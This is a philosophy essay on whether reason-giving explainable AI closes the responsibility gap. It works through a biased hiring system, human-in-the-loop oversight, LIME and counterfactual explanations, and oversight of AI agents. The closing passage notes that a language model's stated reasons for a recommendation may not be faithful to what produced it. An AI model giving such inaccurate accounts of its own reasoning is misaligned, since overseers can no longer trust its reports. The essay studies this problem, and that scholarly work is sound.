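# Reason-giving explainable AI as a reply to the responsibility-gap argument

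## What is the responsibility gap, and why would anyone want to close it?

A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system contributes to a harm and nobody is morally responsible for it, although it would be desirable for someone to be. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that learning machines would produce more and more such cases. Baum, Mantel and colleagues reply in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people can often prevent such gaps. They propose that a person make the final decision and that the AI system give that person the reasons behind its recommendation. The proposal belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

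Their running example is a hiring decision. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. He rules out one applicant, April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. He is of sound mind and knows what he is doing, so April can rightly blame him. She may also have a legal claim under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act or its German counterpart.

In another version of the story, the company uses a fully automated system instead of Herbert to screen, rank and select applicants. The system ranks April last and rejects her because she is a Black woman. (This may happen indirectly, if the software gives weight to her university, hobbies and zip code, which together stand in for race.) April has lost the same job for the same reason as before, but this time no person at the company decided anything about her.

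### Matthias's argument

For ordinary machines, Matthias accepts the natural view that either the builder or the operator must answer for the result. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but not if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle has reason to expect that. Control makes this division fair. The operator can learn how the device behaves from its manual (or, for a candle, from common knowledge), so she can use it as she decides.

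Machines that learn upset the arrangement. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she has control over it. Control requires that she know the particular facts surrounding her action, and that she be able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of those facts.
2. Some machines change the rules by which they act while they are in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine will do in a given situation.
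3. So neither of them is justly responsible for what it does there.
4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
5. So there will be a growing number of harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

Matthias's clearest case is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician steers it from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. In the second version, the vehicle finds its own way and learns as it goes. It stores a video image of each stretch of terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses that estimate to decide whether to go around similar-looking ground. It falls into a hole too. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and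 correctly written, and that the vehicle's choice of route depended on records it gathered only after it landed.

The same reasoning applies to an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually settle at a minimum, but that doesn't establish how long a particular passenger will wait on a particular day. Matthias thinks statistics don't help either, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible.

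This last step looks too quick. A manufacturer that knows how often its product fails has chosen to sell it with that failure rate, and people do blame one another for taking risks without knowing who will be harmed. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. Baum and colleagues answer that indirect blame often falls on nobody, and their case for keeping a person in the loop depends on this claim.

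A third example bears more directly on their proposal. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms, which can cost a healthy patient money and cause great distress. Matthias considers having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and nobody would need it if there were an expert at every machine. Eighteen years later, Baum and colleagues recommend something close to what he rejected. His objection succeeds for the rural clinic, but it has much less force in Herbert's office, where a competent person is already present and the software is there to help him.

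Another difference from the elevator is that the hiring system may have stopped learning before the company installed it. If so, the second premise does not strictly apply, but a weaker claim that Matthias makes does. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so even the people who trained it can only run test cases and observe the outputs. Those tests may not have included an applicant with April's combination of traits.

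### Which responsibility is missing?

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He also lets moral responsibility mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper object of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Baum and colleagues use these terms more strictly, which the rest of their argument requires.

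They first set causal responsibility aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. The fact that he caused it doesn't settle whether he is to blame. Engineers use "responsible" in this causal sense when they trace a failure to a component, and nobody resents the component. The automated hiring system is plainly responsible for April's rejection in the same sense, but that doesn't comfort her.

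A person can also be legally liable without being to blame. A legislature may require the registered keeper of a self-driving car to pay for any damage it does, however careful the keeper has been, without deciding whether anyone did wrong.

That leaves two kinds of moral responsibility, for which Baum and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Shoemaker. Answerability concerns a person's judgment. Others can properly ask an answerable person why she did one thing rather than another, and she can fittingly feel regret or pride about her choice. Accountability concerns a person's regard for other people, and the fitting responses to it are anger and gratitude. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains how someone can have one without the other. A person who weighs reasons competently but has impaired empathy may be answerable but not accountable.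 An adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge reasons poorly and still be well able to feel what she has done to somebody, which makes her accountable but not answerable.

Baum and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean accountability, the sense tied to blame and praise. Their "accountability gap" largely corresponds to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the "culpability gap" in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "accountability gap" for something else.

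### Knowing what one is doing

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she had enough control over it and was suitably aware of it. Matthias treats the awareness condition as part of the control condition. Baum and colleagues work only with the awareness, or epistemic, condition. They hold that nobody is morally responsible for an action or decision without sufficient epistemic access to it. At a minimum, the person must be "in a position to know" what she is doing, under the relevant descriptions.

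In their example, a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbor. On the view of action they adopt, "she flipped the switch", "she turned on the light" and "she electrocuted her neighbor" all describe the same action. She was in a position to know her action under the first two descriptions but not the third. So she may be responsible for flipping the switch, but she is not directly responsible for electrocuting her neighbor.

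Herbert's action also has more than one description. He rejects April's application, and in doing so discriminates against her. In the simple case, he knows he is doing both. But if he had signed off a ranking with no way of learning that it was biased, he might be responsible for rejecting April but not for the discrimination, which is what she would want to blame him for.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that he takes to be a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John had ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would still blame him, though only derivatively, because he was at fault earlier for not informing himself.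 A person is directly responsible for what they do with the relevant awareness, and indirectly responsible for what follows from their own earlier fault.

There is also a dispute about how much awareness is enough, which bears on Baum and colleagues' phrase "in a position to know". The same entry describes a case from Gideon Rosen in which a man buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, then puts it in his wife's tea. The powder is arsenic, and she dies. Because the man had no good reason to trust the chemist, his belief was true but was not knowledge, yet he seems no less blameworthy. If Rosen is right, "in a position to know" is a slightly too strict condition for blame. A manager who strongly and correctly suspects that a ranking is racist, and acts on the ranking anyway, should not escape blame because his evidence was thin.

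Coeckelbergh had linked this condition to explainable AI before 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), he argued that a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system arrived at it does not, in a sense, know what she is doing.

### Two reasons for closing the gap

None of this yet shows that a gap is bad. Peter Königs demands that those who worry about responsibility gaps show both that they exist and that they are a problem. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem" (2025)* answers the second demand by arguing that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be right about the word "gap", and Baum and colleagues also build desirability into their definition. But it leaves open why it is desirable for April to have someone to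 blame. Baum and colleagues offer two reasons.

The first is about incentives. If Herbert is responsible for the decision, others can fittingly blame him and perhaps sanction him for it. That prospect should make him more careful about whom he turns down, which should mean fewer wrongs. They cite only one empirical study as evidence, Fehr and Gächter (2002), so the size of any such effect in hiring remains an open question.

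One may object that someone is always to blame for making or buying a biased system, and that the threat of blame gives this person enough incentive to be careful. Baum and colleagues reply that there may be no such person if nobody could have foreseen the bias. And if the only person at fault works for the developer, many companies can go on using the product carelessly, at least while it stays on the market.

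Some philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, have explained responsibility by the good effects of praise and blame. Critics object that it could then be right to treat someone as guilty even when everybody knows they are innocent. Baum and colleagues avoid this objection because on their view Herbert must first deserve the blame, and the good effects are only a reason to want someone in that position. It is harder for them to answer the objection that a heavy fine on the company, imposed whether or not anyone was at fault, would also make it careful without anyone having to be morally responsible. Their partial answer is that a person who meets the conditions of responsibility is better able to respond to incentives. A penalty for discriminating can hardly change Herbert's behavior if he cannot tell when he is doing it. Even so, the argument from incentives supports having careful institutions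 at least as much as it supports having blameworthy individuals.

The second reason, justice, calls for accountability in particular. If April finds out why she lost the job, she should be able to be angry with someone, and to demand that this person admit the wrong, apologize and make amends. Baum and colleagues compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. The cases seem different, because many people helped set up and use the system that harmed April, while no human being contributed to what happened to Berta. Yet if the gap stays open, the two women are morally in the same situation, because nobody is to blame for either harm.

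The comparison is persuasive, but human involvement cannot be the whole explanation. Many people also helped send Matthias's first vehicle to Mars, yet when it is lost in a sandstorm, nobody feels that someone ought to be to blame. April's case differs partly in the kind of harm. She was passed over because of her race and gender, which is an insult as well as a loss. It also matters that the company could have had a person decide about each applicant, whereas nobody can arrange for someone to be responsible for an earthquake. Read this way, the argument gives a reason to organize hiring so that somebody would be to blame for a rejection like April's, but it does not show that anybody already is.

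Baum and colleagues consider the objection that justice may require less than this. Perhaps April needs only someone answerable, who can state the reasons for the decision and who admits and regrets that it was discriminatory. They grant that this would help to some degree and that April deserves an explanation. But they hold that a victim of discrimination should also be able to feel fitting resentment and call for moral sanctions. They appeal to Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which treats answerability and accountability as distinct forms of responsibility. They concede that the matter is open to further debate. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account against Shoemaker's division. If responsibility is all of one kind, the objector cannot offer April answerability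 as a lesser substitute for accountability.

The reply is strongest when the harm is also an affront. The executive stuck on the 34th floor might be content with an explanation and a check. But the objection is weaker than it first appears, because in the fully automated case nobody is answerable to April either. Being answerable for a decision means being able to give one's reasons for it, and nobody at the company had reasons for rejecting her, since nobody rejected her. Coeckelbergh thinks people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, and he wants a human being to give them, with help from the technology. An objector who asks only for answerability therefore still needs someone who made the decision and can say why.

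## Why a person in the loop, and why does that person need an explanation?

April can only ask for the reasons behind a decision if somebody made it, but blame doesn't obviously need a decision-maker. She might blame the people who built or bought the hiring system. Baum and colleagues have to show that blaming these people often fails before they can recommend putting Herbert back in charge.

No person made the decision in the fully automated case, so a developer or buyer could only be indirectly responsible for it, through some earlier fault. Baum and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that April will find anyone at fault.

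One reason responsibility can be hard to assign is the number of people involved. If a fully self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the fault might lie with the carmaker, the supplier of its laser sensors or the company that runs the car, and then with a particular person at that company. Sometimes the person at fault is hard to find, and companies can use the confusion to avoid blame. But sometimes nobody is at fault, because several people each did something harmless that caused harm only in combination.

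The output may also have been unforeseeable. Developers can test a system thoroughly and still miss an unusual combination of traits that makes it go wrong. Bias is especially hard to test for, because the data often don't record protected characteristics such as sexual orientation, and a system can perform well overall while disadvantaging one group.

Finally, suppose a hiring system is the least biased that anyone could have built, and much better overall than a human manager, but in rare cases it ranks Black queer women from poor backgrounds too low. Then its developers and buyers have done nothing wrong, but a woman it turns away as a result has still suffered discrimination.

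These grounds are not equally strong. A thorough investigation might find a culprit among many contributors. People have written so much about biased algorithms that a developer can hardly claim she could not foresee discrimination against someone, even if she could not foresee that April would be the victim. The argument therefore depends mostly on the possibility that everyone took every reasonable precaution. If a company skipped the tests, it may well be to blame, and Baum and colleagues allow for such additional blame.

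A human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, is easy to identify. Baum and colleagues mention the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its operator, who was there to intervene in an emergency, became the most obvious candidate for blame. Whether such a person deserves the blame depends on what they could know and do at the time.

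### Too many responsible people?

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI causes harm, there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's case of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". A person is answerable in this sense if she contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, whether or not she was at fault.

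In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up when the sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for one. Dan, the owner, has bought fuel-efficient tires that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. Testers, regulators and designers may be answerable too. In practice, however, victims cannot question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

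If Kiener is right, people can be answerable to April even though none of them made the decision about her. The developers can explain why they built and tested the system as they did, but not why April in particular lost out. Kiener does not identify anyone for her to blame, because he is explicitly discussing answerability, not blameworthiness. His argument is compatible with the claim that often nobody is indirectly to blame.

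Kiener anticipates this reply. A gap exists only if something is missing that ought to be there, and he doubts that anyone would need blame once a fair practice of answering was in place. Blame could still follow if the answers revealed a fault. The question is again whether April needs someone to resent. The truck driver's case is a poor guide here, because he did not treat the child as worth less than other people. An assurance that the developers took care does not address the insult to April in the same way. But if none of them held her race against her, an honest answer may be all she can fairly ask of them.

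In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) give a different reason for denying that AI creates a special responsibility gap. A neural network starts from random settings, learns from randomly chosen batches of data, and ends in one of possibly billions of states, each only locally the best. The data it receives in use may also change. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that nobody can separate the outputs developers could have foreseen from those they could not, so developers are responsible for all of them or for none. But they also think human actions are just as unforeseeable, so they see this as a problem with the ordinary notion of responsibility, not a gap that AI creates.

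This does not show that developers are to blame for what happened to April, because they might still be responsible for nothing. It is a bigger problem for Herbert's role, because if nobody can tell which results of human actions were foreseeable, he is no better a target for blame than a developer.

But Søgaard and Stamatiou set a very high bar. They count an event as foreseeable if most people would assign it a high probability under the circumstances. By that standard, a drunk driver's crash is usually unforeseeable, since most drunk drivers get home. People blame the driver anyway, because he could foresee a serious risk of that type of harm. Likewise, a developer who trains a hiring system on the records of a firm that rarely hired women can foresee the risk that it will discriminate against women, without being able to predict any particular ranking.

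In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that there are gaps and propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies voluntarily share responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for.

### What Herbert cannot know

Putting Herbert in the loop gives April someone who made the decision, but there may still be nobody to blame for discriminating against her. Suppose the system recommends rejecting April because of a bias against Black women, and Herbert follows the recommendation. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so he justifiably believes that it has no such bias. His ignorance of the discrimination is not his fault, so he is not indirectly responsible for it. He is not directly responsible either, because he is in a position to know only that he is rejecting April, not that he is discriminating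 against her.

If an explanation shows Herbert that April's race and gender lowered her ranking, he can know that following the ranking would be discriminatory. He may then ignore it and do her no wrong, or follow it and be to blame. If the explanation cites her university, hobbies and zip code instead, he may notice that the university is historically Black and the neighborhood mostly Black, and check how the system ranked otherwise similar candidates. Baum and colleagues admit that even then he may know only that following the recommendation "may very well be discriminatory". If he knows too little about biased software to become suspicious, the blame may belong to whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

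Herbert's position becomes harder when the system disagrees with him. He reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in the top three because she has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. The system's list of three leaves her out without an explanation. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so a contrary opinion could reasonably make him think again.

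Herbert can't tell whether he or the system is wrong. The system may have a bug or a bias against women of color, or it may have detected something he missed. For example, people with April's combination of strengths may tend to leave quickly for better jobs, which would turn his reasons for hiring her into a reason against it. Baum and colleagues argue that either decision would be arbitrary because he cannot compare the system's reasons with his own. He may wrong April by dropping her or harm his company by keeping her. Even if he wanted to sabotage the company with a bad appointment, he would not know which choice would do it. They conclude that he is not directly responsible for his decision.

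Keeping a human in the loop without explanations therefore creates a dilemma. When the system's advice matches Herbert's judgment, or his own reasons are conclusive, the advice is pointless because he would have decided the same way without it. When the advice conflicts with his judgment and his reasons are not conclusive, it might improve his decision, but it also undermines the knowledge he needs to be responsible. With a suitable explanation, he could weigh the system's reasons against his own and resolve the conflict.

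### Does the dilemma hold?

Herbert could simply trust whichever of them has been right more often. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumor is malignant but defers to an AI system that classifies it as benign. The system is more accurate than he is, and he may have disagreed with it before and been wrong. This time the tumor is malignant and the patient dies, but the radiologist's decision was not arbitrary.

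Baum and colleagues concede in a note that track records help in some cases. But they add that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that a record may be hard to establish for a task such as finding the best applicant. This reply is convincing for hiring, since a company seldom finds out how well the people it rejected would have done. It is weaker for radiology, where a biopsy can often show who was right.

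They could have added that a track record does not solve the simpler case of the biased recommendation. It gives Herbert a sound reason to follow the system, but he still doesn't know why it ranked April low. If the cause was her race, he is discriminating without being in a position to know it, and the good record strengthens his excuse.

Herbert could also ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, recommend this for physicians who disagree with a diagnostic system. A colleague could tell him whether he has overrated April, and the two could discuss their reasons. But if the system has detected that people like her soon leave, a colleague who reads the same file will probably miss it too.

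Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that when a clinician and an AI system disagree, both may be wrong, or both partly right. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. The clinical guidelines do not settle the matter, but the doctor has heard about the patient's earlier bad experiences, which the system may be unable to take into account. She therefore has grounds for her decision even without an explanation from the system. Unexplained disagreement can also be useful because it makes someone look at a case again.

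The claim that agreement is pointless is the weakest part of the dilemma. Suppose Herbert and the system each judge correctly in 80% of cases whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. So when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 of every 68 cases), which gives Herbert good reason to be more confident.

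In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to a similar view that they find in Kempt and Nagel's work. Two experts can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a physician has to justify treating the system's output as a confirmation. The 94% figure depends on the errors being independent. If the system learned from Herbert's past decisions and makes exactly his mistakes, they will always agree and will be right only 80% of the time, the same as Herbert alone. Unexplained agreement can therefore be useful only if Herbert has some reason to think that the system does not share his errors. An explanation is one way to get such a reason.

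The objection that Herbert knowingly takes a risk is harder to answer. In the disagreement case, he knows that such systems may have hidden bugs or biases. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush cannot tell whether a deer or a person is behind it, and nobody thinks his ignorance excuses him. Lang and colleagues make the related point that clinicians who choose to rely on an opaque system are responsible for entering into "voluntary epistemic blindness", though not for the system's outputs.

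Baum and colleagues do not address this objection in setting out the dilemma, but they have a possible reply. The hunter can hold his fire, whereas Herbert has to choose somebody, and both his options are risky. If he has reread the file, asked a colleague and found nothing, it is hard to say what more he should have done. This excuse depends on his having no safe option as well as on his ignorance. It does not cover a manager who could have checked and didn't bother.

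The reply must also fit with what they say about zip codes, where it is enough for Herbert to know that his decision may well be discriminatory. If suspicion can be enough when he has an explanation, they cannot demand certainty when he has none. The difference has to be how strong and specific the suspicion is. An explanation that points to April's neighborhood gives him a reason to doubt this ranking in particular, while a general warning about biased software applies equally to every ranking he sees.

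This supports a more modest conclusion than Baum and colleagues draw. Without an explanation, Herbert can still be to blame for relying on the system carelessly, but he will often not be to blame for discriminating against April. An explanation can make him responsible for that as well.

### Decisions that nobody can check one by one

The disagreement case helps answer Matthias, who dismissed expert checking in a footnote as "the trivial solution". It shows why an expert might still want the machine, which may detect patterns the expert misses. But in the rural clinic of Matthias's cancer example, the person in the loop might not be able to judge the system's reasons even if it gave them.

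Baum and colleagues accept some exceptions. A self-driving car may have too little time to hand control to a person, let alone explain why. If such cars prove clearly better than human drivers in some contexts, it may be right to leave the responsibility gap open there. They say the same of decisions with very low stakes, such as film recommendations on a streaming service. They do not extend the exception for time pressure to lethal autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high.

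The exception for cars raises an awkward question about hiring. If a hiring system is much better than a human manager, then a manager who often overrules it may cause more discrimination than he prevents, even though each victim would have someone to blame. Hiring is not urgent or trivial, so neither of their main exceptions covers this case. April's interest in having someone to blame would have to be weighed against other applicants' interest in fair treatment.

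AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, pose a further difficulty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action as these series grow longer and more complex. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person who uses an agent is also expected to prevent harm and authorize important actions. Herbert's task of judging one list is much simpler.

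Baum has since worked on this problem with Kiener and other colleagues. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), they imagine a research group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as an earlier booking. But over a week it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, which she would never have endorsed. She can't review every message without losing the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues propose that she specify in advance what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what it has done and revises these instructions.

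She bears Kiener's strict answerability, not the accountability that Baum and his earlier co-authors wanted for Herbert. A neglected student can demand an answer from her even if her instructions were reasonable, but she can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Baum, Kiener and colleagues also warn that written instructions and regular inspections can give an illusion of control.

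A person who receives reasons could still make the decisions that an agent hands back. For example, a company might let an agent run its recruitment but require it to send Herbert every proposed rejection with the reasons. But this would not have protected the students, because the group leader could have accepted the reason for each refusal, and the harm appeared only in the pattern of refusals.

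## What is a reason explanation, and can an AI system give a true one?

Herbert can't settle his disagreement with the hiring system until he knows why it left April off its list. An accurate printout of the system's numerical weights wouldn't help him. Baum and colleagues think he needs the kind of answer a human coworker would give, which they call a reason explanation. People already use such explanations to understand each other's actions and resolve disagreements.

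### Normative and motivating reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that vegetables are healthy, for example, is a normative reason to eat them. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone relied on, and it may be false. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a person eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so its supposed iron content is not a normative reason to eat it, but is still her motivating reason.

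A reason explanation gives the motivating reasons, which are the reasons the system relied on, so that Herbert can find the system's mistakes. Suppose the system ranks April low because of her zip code, and she also can't start work for six months. Her late start is a normative reason against hiring her, but if the system did not rely on it, citing it would make a discriminatory recommendation look sound. If Herbert learns the motivating reasons, he can check whether they are true and whether they support the recommendation. Even an explanation that contains no good reasons is useful, because it shows him how the system is malfunctioning.

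Baum and colleagues hold that software can rely on a consideration in a functional sense. A piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. If April's zip code lowers her ranking, for example, it is one of the system's motivating reasons for ranking her lower. An explanation of the output can leave out minor considerations, as people do when they explain themselves, but every consideration it cites must have contributed to the output.

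### Disagreements of fact and of relation

Herbert and the system may differ on the facts. If he wrongly believes that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants, and the explanation cites her lack of experience, he can check the files to see which is correct.

They may also accept the same facts but disagree about what those facts count for, or how heavily. Baum and colleagues call this a disagreement of relation. It includes disagreement about facts that change whether, or how strongly, other facts count as reasons. A disabler, for example, stops another fact from counting as a reason, while an attenuator only weakens that reason.

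In the main example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, so that Yale no longer counts in April's favor, and also as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, who in this version has low moral character, agrees that the bribe disables Yale. But he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company, so for him the bribe is a reason to hire her.

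Some invented numbers show why these roles matter. Suppose April's experience counts +3 and Yale counts +4, and a total of 5 or more means "hire". Three different systems could then reject her because of the bribe:

| Role of the bribe | Experience | Yale | Bribe | Total | Total without the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disables Yale | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (reject) | 7 (hire) |
| Only counts against April | +3 | +4 | −4 | 3 (reject) | 7 (hire) |
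| Disables Yale and counts against April | +3 | 0 | −2 | 1 (reject) | 7 (hire) |
| Herbert's view: disables Yale, counts for April | +3 | 0 | +3 | 6 (hire) | 7 (hire) |

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. Here it would be: "If April's mother had not bribed the school, the system would have recommended hiring her." This explanation is true of all three systems, so Herbert can't tell from it which one he has. His system might weigh Yale as he does but ignore the value of good connections, or it might give April full credit for Yale and penalize the bribe.

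If he knows the roles, he can discount the recommendation because the system ignores connections, or he can decide he would rather appoint someone who got into a good university without a bribe. Either way, he knows what he is doing, so he can be responsible for it.

A few more counterfactuals would also give Herbert the answer. Suppose he raises April's experience to +5 and runs the three systems again. The one that both disables Yale and penalizes the bribe still rejects her, with a total of 3, while the other two reach 5 and hire her. If he then deletes Yale from the file as well, the system that only disables Yale still hires her, but the one that only penalizes the bribe rejects her with a total of 1. Baum and colleagues are right that a counterfactual explanation leaves Herbert with extra work, but software could do that work for him, so their objection applies more to a single counterfactual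 than to the method.

### Approximating a black box

Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to extracting reasons from real systems, which may depend on millions of parameters. A system may have no reasoning process to report, because it has learned its task more as a person learns to ride a bicycle. It may have one that nobody can find, because the process is spread across many artificial neurons. Or people might find the process but not understand it, because it has too many dimensions or uses concepts too unlike their own.

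They answer that an approximation can be good enough. When a person explains an action, she also simplifies a far more complicated process in her brain. And even if a system has no reasoning process, people can still interpret its behavior from outside, since its outputs depend systematically on its inputs.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes this comparison with human beings. A person who gives a reason often holds herself to it. If Herbert says he turned April down for lack of experience, he is under some pressure to turn down the next applicant who has as little. An explanation that someone constructs for a hiring system puts no such pressure on the system.

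Baum and colleagues point to LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, as a model for the approximation. Applied to April's file, it works like this:

1. Make many variants of the file by removing or changing some of its features.
2. Run the hiring system on every variant and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble April's real file.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
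5. Report the features with the largest weights.

The simple model is meant to match the system only for files like April's. It can still expose a bad reason, such as when an image classifier labels a picture "wolf" and LIME highlights the snow in the background.

Baum and colleagues regard LIME's output as a starting point for a reason explanation. They want a simple model to which people can properly ascribe reasons, but LIME's usual weighted sum can't represent a disabler. In the system where the bribe only disables Yale, Yale adds 4 points when there is no bribe and nothing when there is one. If all four combinations of Yale and bribe count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives Yale +2 and the bribe −2. Herbert would read that the bribe counted against April, which is false. The simple model therefore has to include disablers from the start.

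Even then, several simple models may fit the same outputs. Suppose nearly everyone from April's neighborhood went to the same university. A model based on zip code and one based on university will match the system about equally well on realistic files. LIME can separate the two features by changing one at a time, but this means running the system on files unlike those it was trained on, where it may behave erratically. Herbert could therefore receive a plausible reason that fits the recommendation but did not contribute to it.

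### Are these really reasons?

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) criticizes Baum and colleagues by name and argues that neither of the two main families of views about reason explanations fits a black-box model. On causal or dispositional views, having a motivating reason involves an attitude that something counts in favor of an action, and it is unclear what inside the model could amount to that attitude. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what made the decision seem good from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed good, and the decision-maker must have recognizable concerns and beliefs. Graff recommends causal explanations instead and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much.

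The functional reading risks turning every cause into a reason. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but he did not miss it for that reason. (*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of which of these kinds of reason explainable AI should copy.) Similarly, a power cut might change April's ranking without being the system's reason for anything. Baum and colleagues can reply that they count only information available to the system as an input, which excludes the power cut but keeps the zip code.

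This dispute matters little for detecting discrimination. "Her zip code lowered her ranking" is a causal claim, and Herbert knows from it what he needs to check. Graff's objection matters more when Baum and colleagues say that the system takes the bribe as evidence that April lacks moral integrity. A score of −2 does not show this, because it may reflect only that people with bribes on file tend to leave early. If Herbert treats the −2 as a colleague's moral judgment, he may give it more authority than it deserves.

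Three of the four authors, together with Maximilian Schlüter, have since defended ascribing reasons to AI. *The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. It concludes that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning, and it answers four objections.

The 2022 paper suggests that a system that makes good recommendations in a wide range of situations isn't just lucky, so it must be responding to facts that favor those recommendations. But a wolf classifier that detects snow will also do well as long as the wolves in its pictures stand in snow. Good performance is evidence that a system responds to something useful, but Herbert needs to know what it responds to.

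The defense does not seem to require that AI systems act as people do. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), Schmidt says that current systems plausibly lack people's power to do something or refrain from it.

### Language models that state their reasons

Herbert could now give the applications to a language model and ask it to explain its recommendation. It would answer in ordinary sentences and could state which facts it treated as disablers. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not match what produced the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

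Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. Researchers usually can't observe this directly, so they change the input and see what changes in response. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers tell a model that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that he wanted to be helpful. When they add that he did it secretly, it answers that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

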